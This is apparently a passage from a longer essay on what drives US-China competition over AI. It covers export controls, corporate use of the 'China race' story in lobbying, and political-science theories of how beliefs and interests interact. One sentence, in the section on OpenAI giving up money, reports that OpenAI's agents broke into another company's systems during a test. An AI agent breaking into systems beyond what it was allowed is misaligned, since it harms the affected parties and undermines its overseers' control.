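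The 1990s fit realism less well. The United States stopped selling arms to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the reason for military cooperation. Yet Washington continued to relax controls on civilian technology with military uses, when realists might have expected it to tighten them. European governments saw China mainly as a market, so American restrictions would have handed sales to foreign competitors. Kot also thinks that Western observers, confident after the Cold War, overestimated how far China would liberalise. A realist can reply that the United States was so far ahead that it could safely take the risk. That is plausible, but replies of this kind make the theory difficult to refute.

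Technology rivalry had returned well before the chip controls of October 2022. Around 2014, the Obama administration began the Third Offset, an effort to counter growing Chinese and Russian military strength with superior technology. In 2015, China published Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in ten advanced industries, including robotics and information technology, and to depend less on foreign suppliers.

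The United States then showed how damaging that dependence could be. In 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop most of its business within weeks. Trump let it resume that summer in return for a $1 billion fine. In May 2019 the department put Huawei, a much larger company, on its Entity List, which restricts what American exporters may sell to listed firms. The official reason was again mainly Iran, though Kot says the wish for leverage in trade talks also played a part. Members of Congress had questioned Huawei about its ties to the Communist Party as early as 2012.

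The pressure lasted through changes of president. Trump banned Americans from investing in companies linked to the Chinese military. Biden disagreed with him about a great deal but kept a revised version of the ban, then went further by restricting chips. Kot also describes a 2018 paper by Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim, published a year before the Huawei listing. Without relying on superintelligence, they argued that a rising power has to pursue innovation and that the dominant power is likely to respond by cutting off its rival's access to technology.

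This history rules out talk of an AGI race as the origin of the rivalry, though such talk could have made the rivalry worse after 2022. Continuity between presidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials in both parties may have shared the same ideas about China, and that could keep policy steady just as the balance of power could. Kot cites scholars who have studied the growing dominance of China hawks in Washington.

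### How separate did China's companies look?

Kot's explanation for the changes in export controls combines realism with perception. Kot argues that American officials loosened controls when China's civilian companies seemed separate from the state and the army, and tightened them when that separation seemed to disappear. In the thesis, Kot tests this explanation by process tracing, following American policy through official documents and earlier histories.

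In the 1990s, as China gave private firms more freedom and turned parts of its arms industry into commercial companies, American export rules came to depend on who was buying. From 1996, for example, civilian buyers in China could get computers capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. The system was still permissive in 2020, when American firms sold China an estimated $22.6 billion of goods covered by dual-use controls, almost 98% of it without a licence.

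Under Xi Jinping, who came to power in 2012, the Communist Party tightened its hold on business. Xi also promoted a strategy called military-civil fusion, which encourages the army to use technology from civilian companies. American officials added one Chinese company after another to the Entity List, but a listed company can set up a new one under another name. Kot thinks these developments led to the country-wide chip controls of 2022, because officials no longer believed they could separate safe buyers from dangerous ones.

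The list grew quickly. Kot, who used a language model to sort the entries by reason, counted 132 Chinese entries justified by military use in May 2019 and 712 in March 2025. Military use was the reason for about two-thirds of the Chinese entries added in that period. The phrase "military modernization" appears in at least 471 of the justifications, and "military-civil fusion" appears in 175.

These counts show what reasons the government gave, but not that it would have acted differently without them. Kot also uses the strictness of export controls to measure how threatened American officials felt, so the thesis cannot easily show that the fear came before the controls. Hostility to China might also have caused both the controls and the suspicion of Chinese companies. Kot acknowledges this and suggests comparing two periods of equal hostility, one in which Chinese companies looked more independent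 than in the other, but doubts that two such periods exist.

Even so, the thesis describes a motive that does not depend on believing in a race. An official who thought AGI was a fantasy could still worry that chips sold to a Chinese cloud company would be used to design missiles. Officials in Beijing could have the same kind of worry about the United States. Some scholars think public and private institutions are more integrated in American defence research than in China's, and Chinese strategists have studied the American system closely. Kot did not examine how threatening they found it, so only the American half of the dilemma has much evidence here.

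### A sprint or a long contest

Realism implies a sprint for AGI only if one also assumes that AGI is close and that arriving first brings lasting dominance. If both governments believed this, most realists would expect them to sprint. If they thought AI was more like electricity, realism would predict a slower and broader competition.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and the rise of great powers, makes the case for the slower version. In Kot's summary, he argues that a country gains more power in the long run by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than by having the most advanced version of it. Before the First World War, German firms led the world in chemicals, but Ding gives more weight to how American industry adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. Applied to AI, his argument favours training many engineers who can fit it to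 ordinary businesses over spending most of the money on the most advanced models. A country whose best model was a few months behind would lose little if its factories and hospitals used AI better. China's emphasis on adoption fits his argument well.

Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to learn and install, which took decades. If AI could do much of that work itself, or speed up its own development as Aschenbrenner expects, those cases would be a poor guide. Whether the competition is a sprint or a long contest depends more on which view of the technology is right than on anything in realist theory.

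Governments' behaviour looked more like Ding's contest, at least in the earlier evidence. Kot cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found in 2021 that military spending on AI was far below the level of a traditional arms race. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a thesis at the University of Chicago, classifies the competition as mainly a "latent" arms race, over things such as chips, computing power and talent. A slower race is not necessarily safer, since the thesis associates latent races most closely with paths to war and finds that races for survival can sometimes give rivals a reason to cooperate. It uses realism to explain the pressure to compete, but also argues that calling the competition an arms race helps to produce one.

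### Why are American allies not in the race?

Kot argues that capabilities alone do not determine how threatening a country looks. Taiwan, a friend of the United States, makes chips that American AI companies cannot do without, yet Kot notes that its dominance troubles the United States much less than China's progress does. Wendt made the same point about British and Soviet missiles.

Realists answer, first, that most allies are too far behind to matter. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts only one real European AI company, France's Mistral, and reports that its best model ranked 114th on a leaderboard. Second, they argue that allies who rely on American protection have little reason to use their technology against the United States and may add to its strength. Taiwan is the clearest case, because it needs American help against China.

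A better test would be an ally strong enough to overtake the United States in an important technology. Japan came close in the 1980s. In 1987 the Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics in a dispute over computer chips, so friendship did not prevent economic rivalry. But Washington did not treat Japan as a military enemy or try to cut it off from advanced technology, as it later did with China. A realist would attribute this to the American troops based in Japan and both countries' fear of the Soviet Union. A constructivist would attribute it to Americans having come to see Japan as a friend. No American ally now has an AI industry large and independent enough to repeat the test.

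## Who gains from the race story, and does that explain the competition?

Realists and constructivists write mostly about governments, but private companies build most American AI, and many of them gain when officials worry about China. The political-economy account starts with those gains.

In politics, a few organisations with a lot at stake usually lobby harder than a large public in which each person has a little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and would be worth $30 to each of 330 million Americans. The public would gain nearly twice what the companies lost. Yet hardly anyone would give up a weekend to defend a $30 benefit, while each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars fighting the rule.

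The companies still need an argument, because few voters would accept a risk for someone else's profits, though more might accept one to keep their country safe. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, says the idea of an arms race with China wins American AI firms government support. It says the idea also makes anyone who wants to hold the firms to account seem to be harming the national interest, and makes the firms look too strategically important to fail.

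Companies, too, know things that officials don't, which is why Rendall and colleagues compare them with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats. But their inside knowledge is mostly about the technology, and they may know no more about China than anyone else. From 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that keeping up would take billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, summarises the New Yorker investigation that uncovered this. When officials asked for a source, Altman replied, "I've heard things." Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, and one official concluded that Altman's claim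 was a sales pitch.

In that case officials could check the story, and it failed. They would have found it much harder to check a claim about how soon OpenAI could build AGI.

Politicians who want a larger state can use the race story as easily as companies that want fewer rules. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which included many people from the industry, asked for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) draws on Andrew Elrod's argument that President Biden used the rivalry with China to justify expensive industrial policy after Congress blocked much of his social programme.

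### What companies have used the story for

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the industry's part in the race story. Liu's article in Transformer, based largely on the paper, follows that story from 2017 to the spring of 2026 through advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, press reports and interviews with China specialists. The critics have connections of their own. The article discloses that Hashim edits Transformer and that Transformer's main funder also paid for two research centres that, in Liu's account, helped shape Biden's chip policy.

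One of the earliest examples has little to do with AGI. In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Notes prepared for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier Zuckerberg had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

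Zuckerberg was describing ordinary rivalry, with no finish line. The AI Now Institute records that companies later used much the same argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills and a bill on AI accountability. This is some of the best evidence that companies could oppose regulation without the race belief, because they had a usable argument about China before many people in Washington were thinking about superintelligence.

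China has been used as an argument against regulating AI both because its companies might be freer and because its government regulates too much. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives frequently appealed to competition and hostility between countries. Some senators then took up the idea that unrestricted AI development protects American values. One speaker warned the Senate against adopting regulations that China already had.

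In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that differing state laws would give China a chance to get ahead.

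In March 2025, while officials were preparing the AI Action Plan, OpenAI made a submission to the White House. By Transformer's count, it mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for government offices, and loosen copyright rules on the material that companies use to train their models.

OpenAI's argument for its copyright request has merit, because a Chinese developer that ignored copyright would have more to train on. But a company that copyright holders might sue would want the same change even without competition from China. Both reasons lead to the same request, so we can't tell from the submission which mattered more to OpenAI.

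Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for help with energy and warned that American developers might otherwise have to move overseas. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI went further and threatened to relocate if the government did not support it enough. That threat is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that American leadership is vital to democracy, though it may make sense as a negotiating tactic.

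Defence contractors had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Alex Karp of Palantir argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

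The defence secretary, Mark Esper, was already asking technology companies in 2019 to work with the military on AI, and gave China's ambitions as a reason. Contractors who repeat the Pentagon's own worries may therefore win a larger share of its budget without having persuaded it to spend more.

Companies and their owners have also put money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections). By spring 2026 it had raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that it says would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs of its own. Sums this large show that the donors think regulation could cost them a lot, but not that voters or candidates care about the argument about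 China.

### Would American companies race each other anyway?

The spending fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the real race to AGI is among American companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course to spend a combined $320 billion in 2025, as Phenomenal World reports, while expected AI spending in all of China was $98 billion. Zhipu AI, one of China's better-known developers, had raised around $2 billion in total by the spring of 2026, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

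A company that mainly feared Zhipu would not need to outspend it so heavily. If every Chinese developer closed, Google would still have to compete with OpenAI, and OpenAI with Anthropic. The companies also had commercial reasons to build. Borrowing was cheap, their share prices were high, and Microsoft's finance chief told investors in July 2025 that demand for its AI services was still improving.

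In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then lost almost $600 billion of its market value, though it later recovered. Investors seem to have judged, hastily, that AI companies would need fewer chips. If they had thought of AI spending as a national race, they might have expected American companies to respond by buying even more.

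The China argument matters more for things that only governments can provide. Companies can finance a data centre themselves, but they can't give themselves planning permission, a copyright exemption or protection from state laws. The AI Action Plan promised faster approval for AI infrastructure and discouraged state regulation. Without the race story, most of the private money would probably still be there, but companies might get less for it, or wait longer, because they would have to argue for government help on the basis of jobs and growth instead.

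Some investors, however, may put up money because they expect the government to protect an industry it considers vital to national security. In that case, the race story indirectly supports private spending, by an amount that is very hard to estimate.

### Nvidia and Anthropic

Two American companies agree that the United States must win against China, and disagree about whether to sell it chips.

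Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Biden's rules limited what it could ship, so it designed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Nvidia took an inventory charge of several billion dollars when Trump's Commerce Department required licences for the H20 too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person, arguing that America is better off if China depends on American chips than if it has none. Trump dropped the ban, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the rules were loosened further in January 2026 to cover more powerful chips. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

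Anthropic buys chips, competes with Chinese developers, and wants tighter export controls on chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. The group would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted its terms.

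You could guess which side each company takes on chip exports from what it buys and sells, but not from its desire to beat China, which both companies share. The race story alone can't settle export policy, because it supports opposite policies depending on what "winning" means. For Huang, it means that the world uses American technology, while for Amodei, it means that democracies get to powerful AI first.

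This is good evidence that interests matter, but beliefs about AGI would predict the same split. People who think a decisive lead is only a few years away will see selling chips to a rival as reckless, while those who think AI is more like electricity will want to keep the customers. Anthropic was founded by researchers who left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them, which would explain why they take AGI seriously. In the Trump administration, which has been friendlier to chip sales, the adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". But Krishnan used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so we can't separate belief from interest in his case either.

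Other companies fit the interest explanation less well. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also build models and buy huge quantities of chips, so they might be expected to side with Anthropic, yet the trade association that represents them has resisted tighter controls. They may care more about foreign customers, or about rules that would affect their data centres abroad, but a plausible interest is easy to find once a company's position is known. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted the positions beforehand.

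People who sell neither chips nor models also disagree about the controls. *Why America Wins*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that the contest "all comes down to compute" and that Washington can tighten its restrictions. The forecasters' view is close to Anthropic's, but they have no AI to sell, so a sales motive can't explain it.

A company's interests may explain what it wants, but the timing of the companies' arguments suggests that what they can ask for depends partly on what officials believe. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest in March 2025 that China should have leading American AI hardware. By September, the head of the chip maker AMD was conceding in a sentence that the most advanced chips should be controlled, then moving on to the opportunity to sell American technology around the world. Chip makers had wanted Chinese customers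 just as much in March, but officials had since become more willing to listen.

### Giving up money

Companies sometimes act against their immediate interest, which helps to show how much it explains.

Google depended on its employees, and many of them protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. The company then banned the use of its technology for weapons and kept the ban until February 2025. During that time, it turned down a type of work that its competitors were pursuing, while its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was warning the government about China.

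OpenAI's staff had a similar effect on what insiders called the "countries plan". In 2017 Brockman suggested playing world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then its policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to give OpenAI money because it would be dangerous not to. The company dropped the plan after employees talked about leaving. OpenAI has since described these discussions as being about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, the New Yorker responded, based on documents from the time, that the plan was real and that executives liked it.

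The episode is probably the clearest case of people in the industry discussing how to profit from a race between countries. But the people who would have had to carry out the plan refused, which also shows the limits of the profit motive.

More recently, Altman has accepted delays that cost OpenAI money. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, he told Axios that progress on safety would probably set the company's pace from then on (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). According to Fortune, he also put off selling shares to the public that year, saying that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment", and said that a deal on AI between the United States and China would earn both leaders the Nobel Peace Prize. Less than two years earlier, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) had reported his support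 for the president-elect in the AI race with China.

Altman would not talk like this if he believed that China would win at the first American delay, or if he cared only about next year's sales. He may have changed his mind about the danger. He may also have seen that another accident would bring lawsuits and much harsher rules, so that slowing down was good business. Either way, OpenAI's interests did not lead automatically to the race story, because the company had to decide what those interests were, and its beliefs about AI affected that decision.

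### Does profit explain the policy?

Companies can profit from the race story without causing the competition, and the story may be true even if they paid to spread it. Their profits explain a policy only if they told the story because of what they stood to gain, it persuaded or helped the officials who made the decision, and those officials would otherwise have decided differently. Most of the published evidence concerns the first condition.

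The companies seem more likely to have spread and intensified an existing fear than to have created it. Liu dates the fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed the plan at once.

Some evidence suggests that the race story persuades officials. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But several of Trump's advisers came from the companies or funds that benefit from the race story, and they may need no persuading. A former investor who already dislikes regulation, for example, might use the story only to justify that view in public.

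Donations are weaker evidence of influence than they look. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. But the fund raised $239 million, so each gift was less than half a percent of the total. Because these donors all gave the same amount, the gifts can't explain why one later got its way and another did not.

The AI industry does not always get its way, and a list of the times companies mentioned China and then got what they wanted would leave out its defeats. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but Congress did not enact it. The chip controls of 2022 went ahead even though they closed off a large market for American chip makers. In May 2026 Sacks may have delayed Trump's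 order with a telephone call, but Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a faction around the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that wanted it signed. More than 60 of Trump's own supporters, including Steve Bannon, had asked for mandatory testing of advanced models. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a month of extra speed matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could reduce. The belief assumes that a faster country can keep its lead, that regulation would slow it down considerably, and that speed makes it safer overall. Abiri argues that all three assumptions are false. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safety rules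 might not last. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty. Abiri concludes that the belief survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want simple stories.

Abiri may be right about the policy even if he is wrong about why people support it. People accept bad arguments for many reasons. He cites research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon on mental biases that favour hawkish choices. Those biases would affect even officials with nothing to gain. The shrinking gap can also support the other side, because someone who fears a Chinese victory would see a two percent lead as a reason to hurry.

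### The companies may be right

The people who build a technology are often the first to see what it can do. If AI were about to give one country a decisive advantage, companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be the first to warn of it. Their warnings would probably sound self-interested, but it would be a mistake to ignore them for that reason. Liu, who criticizes the race story, accepts that some of the people telling it are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

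The companies can also point out that China's government has said it wants to lead the world in AI, and that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Worrying about delay isn't foolish either. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order that Trump postponed, but they call a 90-day wait before release "a real cost in a fast-moving race". They think someone could sincerely believe that the government's early look at a model isn't worth the wait.

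But some claims in the race story have better support than others. The companies said that AI would improve very quickly, and it has. Altman's claim that China had an AI Manhattan Project is the one claim about China that officials are known to have checked in detail, and they found no evidence for it. The claim that a particular law will hand China the lead is the hardest to assess. Companies have said this about privacy, antitrust, safety testing and state regulation since 2018. It could be true of one of these and not the others, but companies give the same warning whatever the law contains, so the warning does little to help legislators tell which.

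Someone can sincerely believe the race story and still have a conflict of interest. Aschenbrenner published his essay about superintelligence and China in 2024, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. By the spring of 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. These investments fit a cynical reading, in which the essay advertised the fund, but they also fit a sincere one, because someone who really expected a race to superintelligence would buy those shares. Owning them would then give him another reason to keep believing in the race.

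## Can beliefs and material interests be separated?

Beliefs and interests can strengthen each other in governments as well as in investors like Aschenbrenner, and political scientists have proposed several explanations for how this happens.

### Groups that come to believe their own story

Jack Snyder (not Glenn Snyder, who reviewed Mearsheimer's theory) asked in *Myths of Empire* (1991) why industrial great powers so often expanded until they damaged themselves. He blamed the idea that a state can be safe only if it expands, and then asked where that idea came from.

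Snyder's account begins with groups that each want something different from the state. In Germany before the First World War, the navy and the steel makers wanted battleships, the big landowners wanted tariffs on grain, and the army wanted to prepare a quick attack on France. Groups like these trade support, which political scientists call logrolling. The combined programme can be more dangerous than any of its parts. Germany's fleet alarmed Britain, its tariffs hurt Russian farmers, and its war plans threatened France. None of the groups really wants a war, according to Kelly's retelling in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)* (2012).

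The coalition also has to justify all this to everyone else, who will pay for it, and national survival is the best justification available. Snyder found the same arguments in country after country. One was that a small loss far away would bring down the whole empire. In 1898 Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, an outpost on the Upper Nile. The British feared a series of events, each of them implausible: France would dam the river there, the ruin of Egypt would set off a revolt, and Britain would lose the Suez Canal and be cut off from India.

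Many people then come to believe the arguments, often including those who first made them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this process "blowback". Snyder wrote in *Imperial Temptations* (2003) that the Kaiser's ministers knew they were manipulating the public, but that their audiences believed in German nationalism "with utmost conviction". Those audiences included the generation that formed the Nazi movement.

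By this stage, leaders who want to change course may be unable to. The public thinks that retreat means ruin, and so do many younger officials, who grew up with the story. In imperial Japan, a civilian planning board pointed out contradictions in the militarists' thinking, and the government fired its experts. In several of Snyder's cases, the elites who had started the story lost power partly because of it.

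Blowback can take less than a generation. Jervis, in *Understanding the Bush Doctrine* (2003), noted that people tend to act in line with the explanations they have given for their own behaviour, so a doctrine could guide policy "even if it were originally a rationalization". For example, an official who uses China as an excuse to drop a safety rule this year might drop the next one because China has become the real reason.

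Rendall and colleagues draw on Snyder when they compare technology lobbyists with earlier interest groups. An AI coalition of the kind Snyder describes could include a model developer that wants fewer rules, a power company that wants faster permits, and a defence agency that wants a bigger budget. None of them cares much about the others' requests, but each can justify its own by the need to beat China. If Snyder is right, the companies might later want a deal with China and find that officials will not consider one. Something like this may have happened in September 2026. Altman, who had warned officials about China for years, joined a call for slower development, and Trump rejected it. But Trump's dislike of regulation could also explain the rejection.

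In another of Snyder's myths, expansionists often described their main enemy as bent on their destruction, yet too weak or timid to resist a bold move. Rendall and colleagues find something similar in Aschenbrenner's essay. He treats China as a grave danger, but seems to assume that it would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and that the United States would then frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it with acceptable losses.

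The comparison has limits. Snyder was explaining a belief he considered false, and the race belief may turn out to be true. True beliefs, like false ones, spread and outlast the people who first promoted them. Snyder also thought democracies were better at correcting themselves, and gave the American retreat from Vietnam as an example.

The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on why American leaders exaggerate threats, gives a reason to doubt that democracy will correct exaggeration about an AI race. People find out whether a threat is real when a mistake would hurt them badly. Young men who could be drafted and killed in Vietnam learned more about the war and were more likely to oppose it. When a policy only raises taxes slightly, hardly anyone checks. An AI race could harm the public far more than a small tax increase, but few people can judge how likely an accident is,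 and even fewer can judge what China is doing.

### What ideas add to interests

In *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane accepted that people mostly pursue their own interests and identified three things ideas could add.

Ideas can guide people who know what they want but not how to get it. An official who wants the United States to be safe still needs some theory of AI to choose a policy. One who thinks AI resembles the atomic bomb might support a crash programme, while one who thinks it resembles electricity might prefer to train more engineers.

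Ideas can also help people settle on one option when several would suit them. Economists call such an option a focal point. One chapter of the book describes how European governments wanted freer trade with each other but could have arranged it in many ways. They settled on a principle from a court ruling, that each country should generally accept goods lawfully sold in another. US officials who agree that they must do something about China could fund research, restrict chips or admit more foreign engineers. If they think of the competition as a race, they are more likely to choose whatever looks most like speeding up or slowing China down.

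Finally, once an idea is part of an institution, it can shape what officials do even after they stop believing it. Suppose Congress required an annual report on the American lead over China in computing power. Staff would keep measuring the lead, and officials would keep explaining why it had shrunk, even if nobody in office still thought the lead mattered.

Goldstein and Keohane asked researchers to start by assuming that ideas make no difference, and to drop this assumption only if interests and power fail to explain a policy. This guards against overstating the influence of ideas. But it also leads researchers to attribute a policy to interests whenever ideas and interests both favor it, as they often do in AI policy.

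Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, doubted that beliefs and material interests could be separated like this. They used "strategic social construction" to mean calculated efforts to change what other people want or think is right. Altman's warnings about a Chinese Manhattan Project may have been such an effort, since he could get public money for OpenAI only by changing what officials believed. If so, explaining the warnings by interest or belief alone would be incomplete.

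### Winning without persuading anyone

The explanations so far assume that somebody believes the story. Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, argued that political language can work without changing anyone's mind. They thought persuasion was a poor basis for research, partly because nobody can observe whether a politician has really been persuaded. They proposed studying "rhetorical coercion" instead, in which a speaker makes an argument in front of an audience and opponents give way because they can't find a reply the audience would accept.

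Their main example was the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men must serve in the army. Druze leaders argued that people who did the same military service as Jewish citizens should have the same rights. Israeli politicians had long praised military service as the mark of a good citizen, so they could not easily reject the argument, whatever they thought of the Druze.

The story of an AI race can change policy even if nobody involved believes it. A senator might want to license frontier models and think the race is a fiction. If a colleague says on television that licensing will hand the future to China, the senator could reply that there is no race, but voters might think that naive. The senator might then drop the bill to avoid the fight. This could happen even if the colleague and the voters don't believe in the race either, as long as the senator thinks the voters do.

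Even if officials filled their private emails with jokes about the China threat, the story of that threat could still have affected them. To find out whether it did, a researcher would need to know what they had wanted to do and why they gave it up.

The senator could also reply that an American AI disaster would help China more than a licensing rule would. In 2026, Bannon and other Trump supporters asked for mandatory testing, which shows that even people close to the president could openly demand regulation. So race talk can make opposition harder but not impossible, and its effect probably depends on how well the opponents have prepared.

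### Interests that depend on beliefs

What a company stands to gain from AI policy depends on what will happen, and nobody knows that yet. Its accounts alone therefore can't establish where its interest lies.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and would earn $70 billion from ordinary AI services over its life, plus another $400 billion if AGI arrived in time. An investor would break even, on average, if the chance of that were 7.5%. One who puts the chance at 2% expects to get back $78 billion and doesn't build, while one who puts it at 10% expects $110 billion and does. Unlike the first investor, the second now has a material interest in cheap electricity and quick planning permission because of what they believe about AGI.

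Someone can believe that AGI will be profitable without believing that it will give one country a decisive advantage. An investor might expect AGI to make large profits for companies in ten countries, without any of those countries dominating the others. A general might think that AGI will decide the next war and still consider AI companies a terrible investment, because the government would take them over or competition would reduce their profits. Investors' excitement about AGI is therefore weak evidence that they believe in a decisive national advantage.

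The two beliefs can still support each other. Suppose officials who fear China promise the data centre $20 billion in extra public contracts. The chance of AGI needed for the project to break even falls from 7.5% to 2.5%, so an investor who estimates that chance at 5% will now build. That investor may not care who wins the race, but now has a reason to hope officials keep worrying about it.

### What share of the competition is due to belief?

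Even if beliefs and material interests both matter, there may be no answer to how much each contributes. An example with invented numbers shows why. Let 100 be the present level of competitive effort, including spending, restrictions and resistance to agreements. The table gives the level in two imaginary worlds.

| | Causes reinforce each other | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither belief nor interest | 10 | 10 |
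| Belief alone | 20 | 90 |
| Interest alone | 60 | 90 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the first world, removing the belief cuts effort from 100 to 60, a fall of 40. Removing the interest instead cuts it to 20, a fall of 80. The two falls add up to 120, but the belief and the interest together raised effort by only 90.

The extra 30 arises because the causes strengthen each other's effects. Belief alone adds 10 and interest alone adds 50, which makes 60. The other 30 appears only when both are present, perhaps because lobbying works better on officials who are already afraid. Removing either cause removes that 30, so both subtractions include it. One analyst could correctly say that effort would fall by 40% without the belief, and another that it would fall by 80% without the interest.

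One way to divide the 30 is to split it equally, which gives belief 25 and interest 65, for a total of 90. Economists use this method, called the Shapley value, to divide costs fairly among partners. But effort would fall by 40 if the belief disappeared, so the 25 understates the effect of removing it.

In the second world, removing either cause alone lowers effort by only 10, but removing both lowers it by 90. A researcher who tested the causes one at a time might therefore conclude that neither mattered much. Sacks's telephone call to Trump may have been a case of this kind.

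We can't tell which world we live in from today's level of effort, because it is 100 in both. To find out, researchers need a time, a country or a policy area in which either the beliefs or the material interests were missing.

The table also assumes that one cause can disappear without changing the other. If officials stopped believing in a decisive national advantage, most of the commercial interest in AI would probably survive, and 60 might be about right for the first world. If everyone stopped expecting AGI at all, many investors would lose their reason to build, and effort would fall between 60 and 10.

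### When belief starts a policy and interests keep it going

A belief can also drive a policy at first and merely justify it later. Suppose that officials who fear losing the race set up a $5 billion-a-year programme of government data centres that no company had asked for. Eight years later, it employs 20,000 people in six states, and several firms sell it most of what they make. The programme would never have existed without the officials' fear, but if they lost that fear in the eighth year, the suppliers and the six states' senators would probably keep it going.

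*Alarums and Excursions* explains the second half of this sequence. A large security policy creates organisations that depend on it, and those organisations warn of dangers to protect themselves. New politicians grow up hearing the warnings and repeat them because they believe them or because it seems safe. The Cato Institute's chapter begins the process with leaders who exaggerate threats to sell an ambitious foreign policy, so the first people to believe the warnings may be these later politicians. But a policy that began in sincere fear would create the same dependent organisations.

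When a threat fades, those organisations have more to lose and may warn about it more. Race talk could therefore increase while belief in the race declines. Counting how often officials and companies mention China would then make that belief appear to be growing.

### Could these accounts be wrong?

An account that says only that beliefs and interests both matter can explain any policy, because whatever a company's interests fail to predict can be attributed to beliefs, and vice versa. More specific accounts avoid this problem because evidence could show them to be wrong.

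Snyder's theory would be wrong about AI if the idea of a race had spread mainly through people who gained nothing from it, or if officials dropped it as soon as their backers did. The theory also implies that countries facing similar threats will behave differently if their domestic coalitions differ. Similar behaviour despite different coalitions would favour realism.

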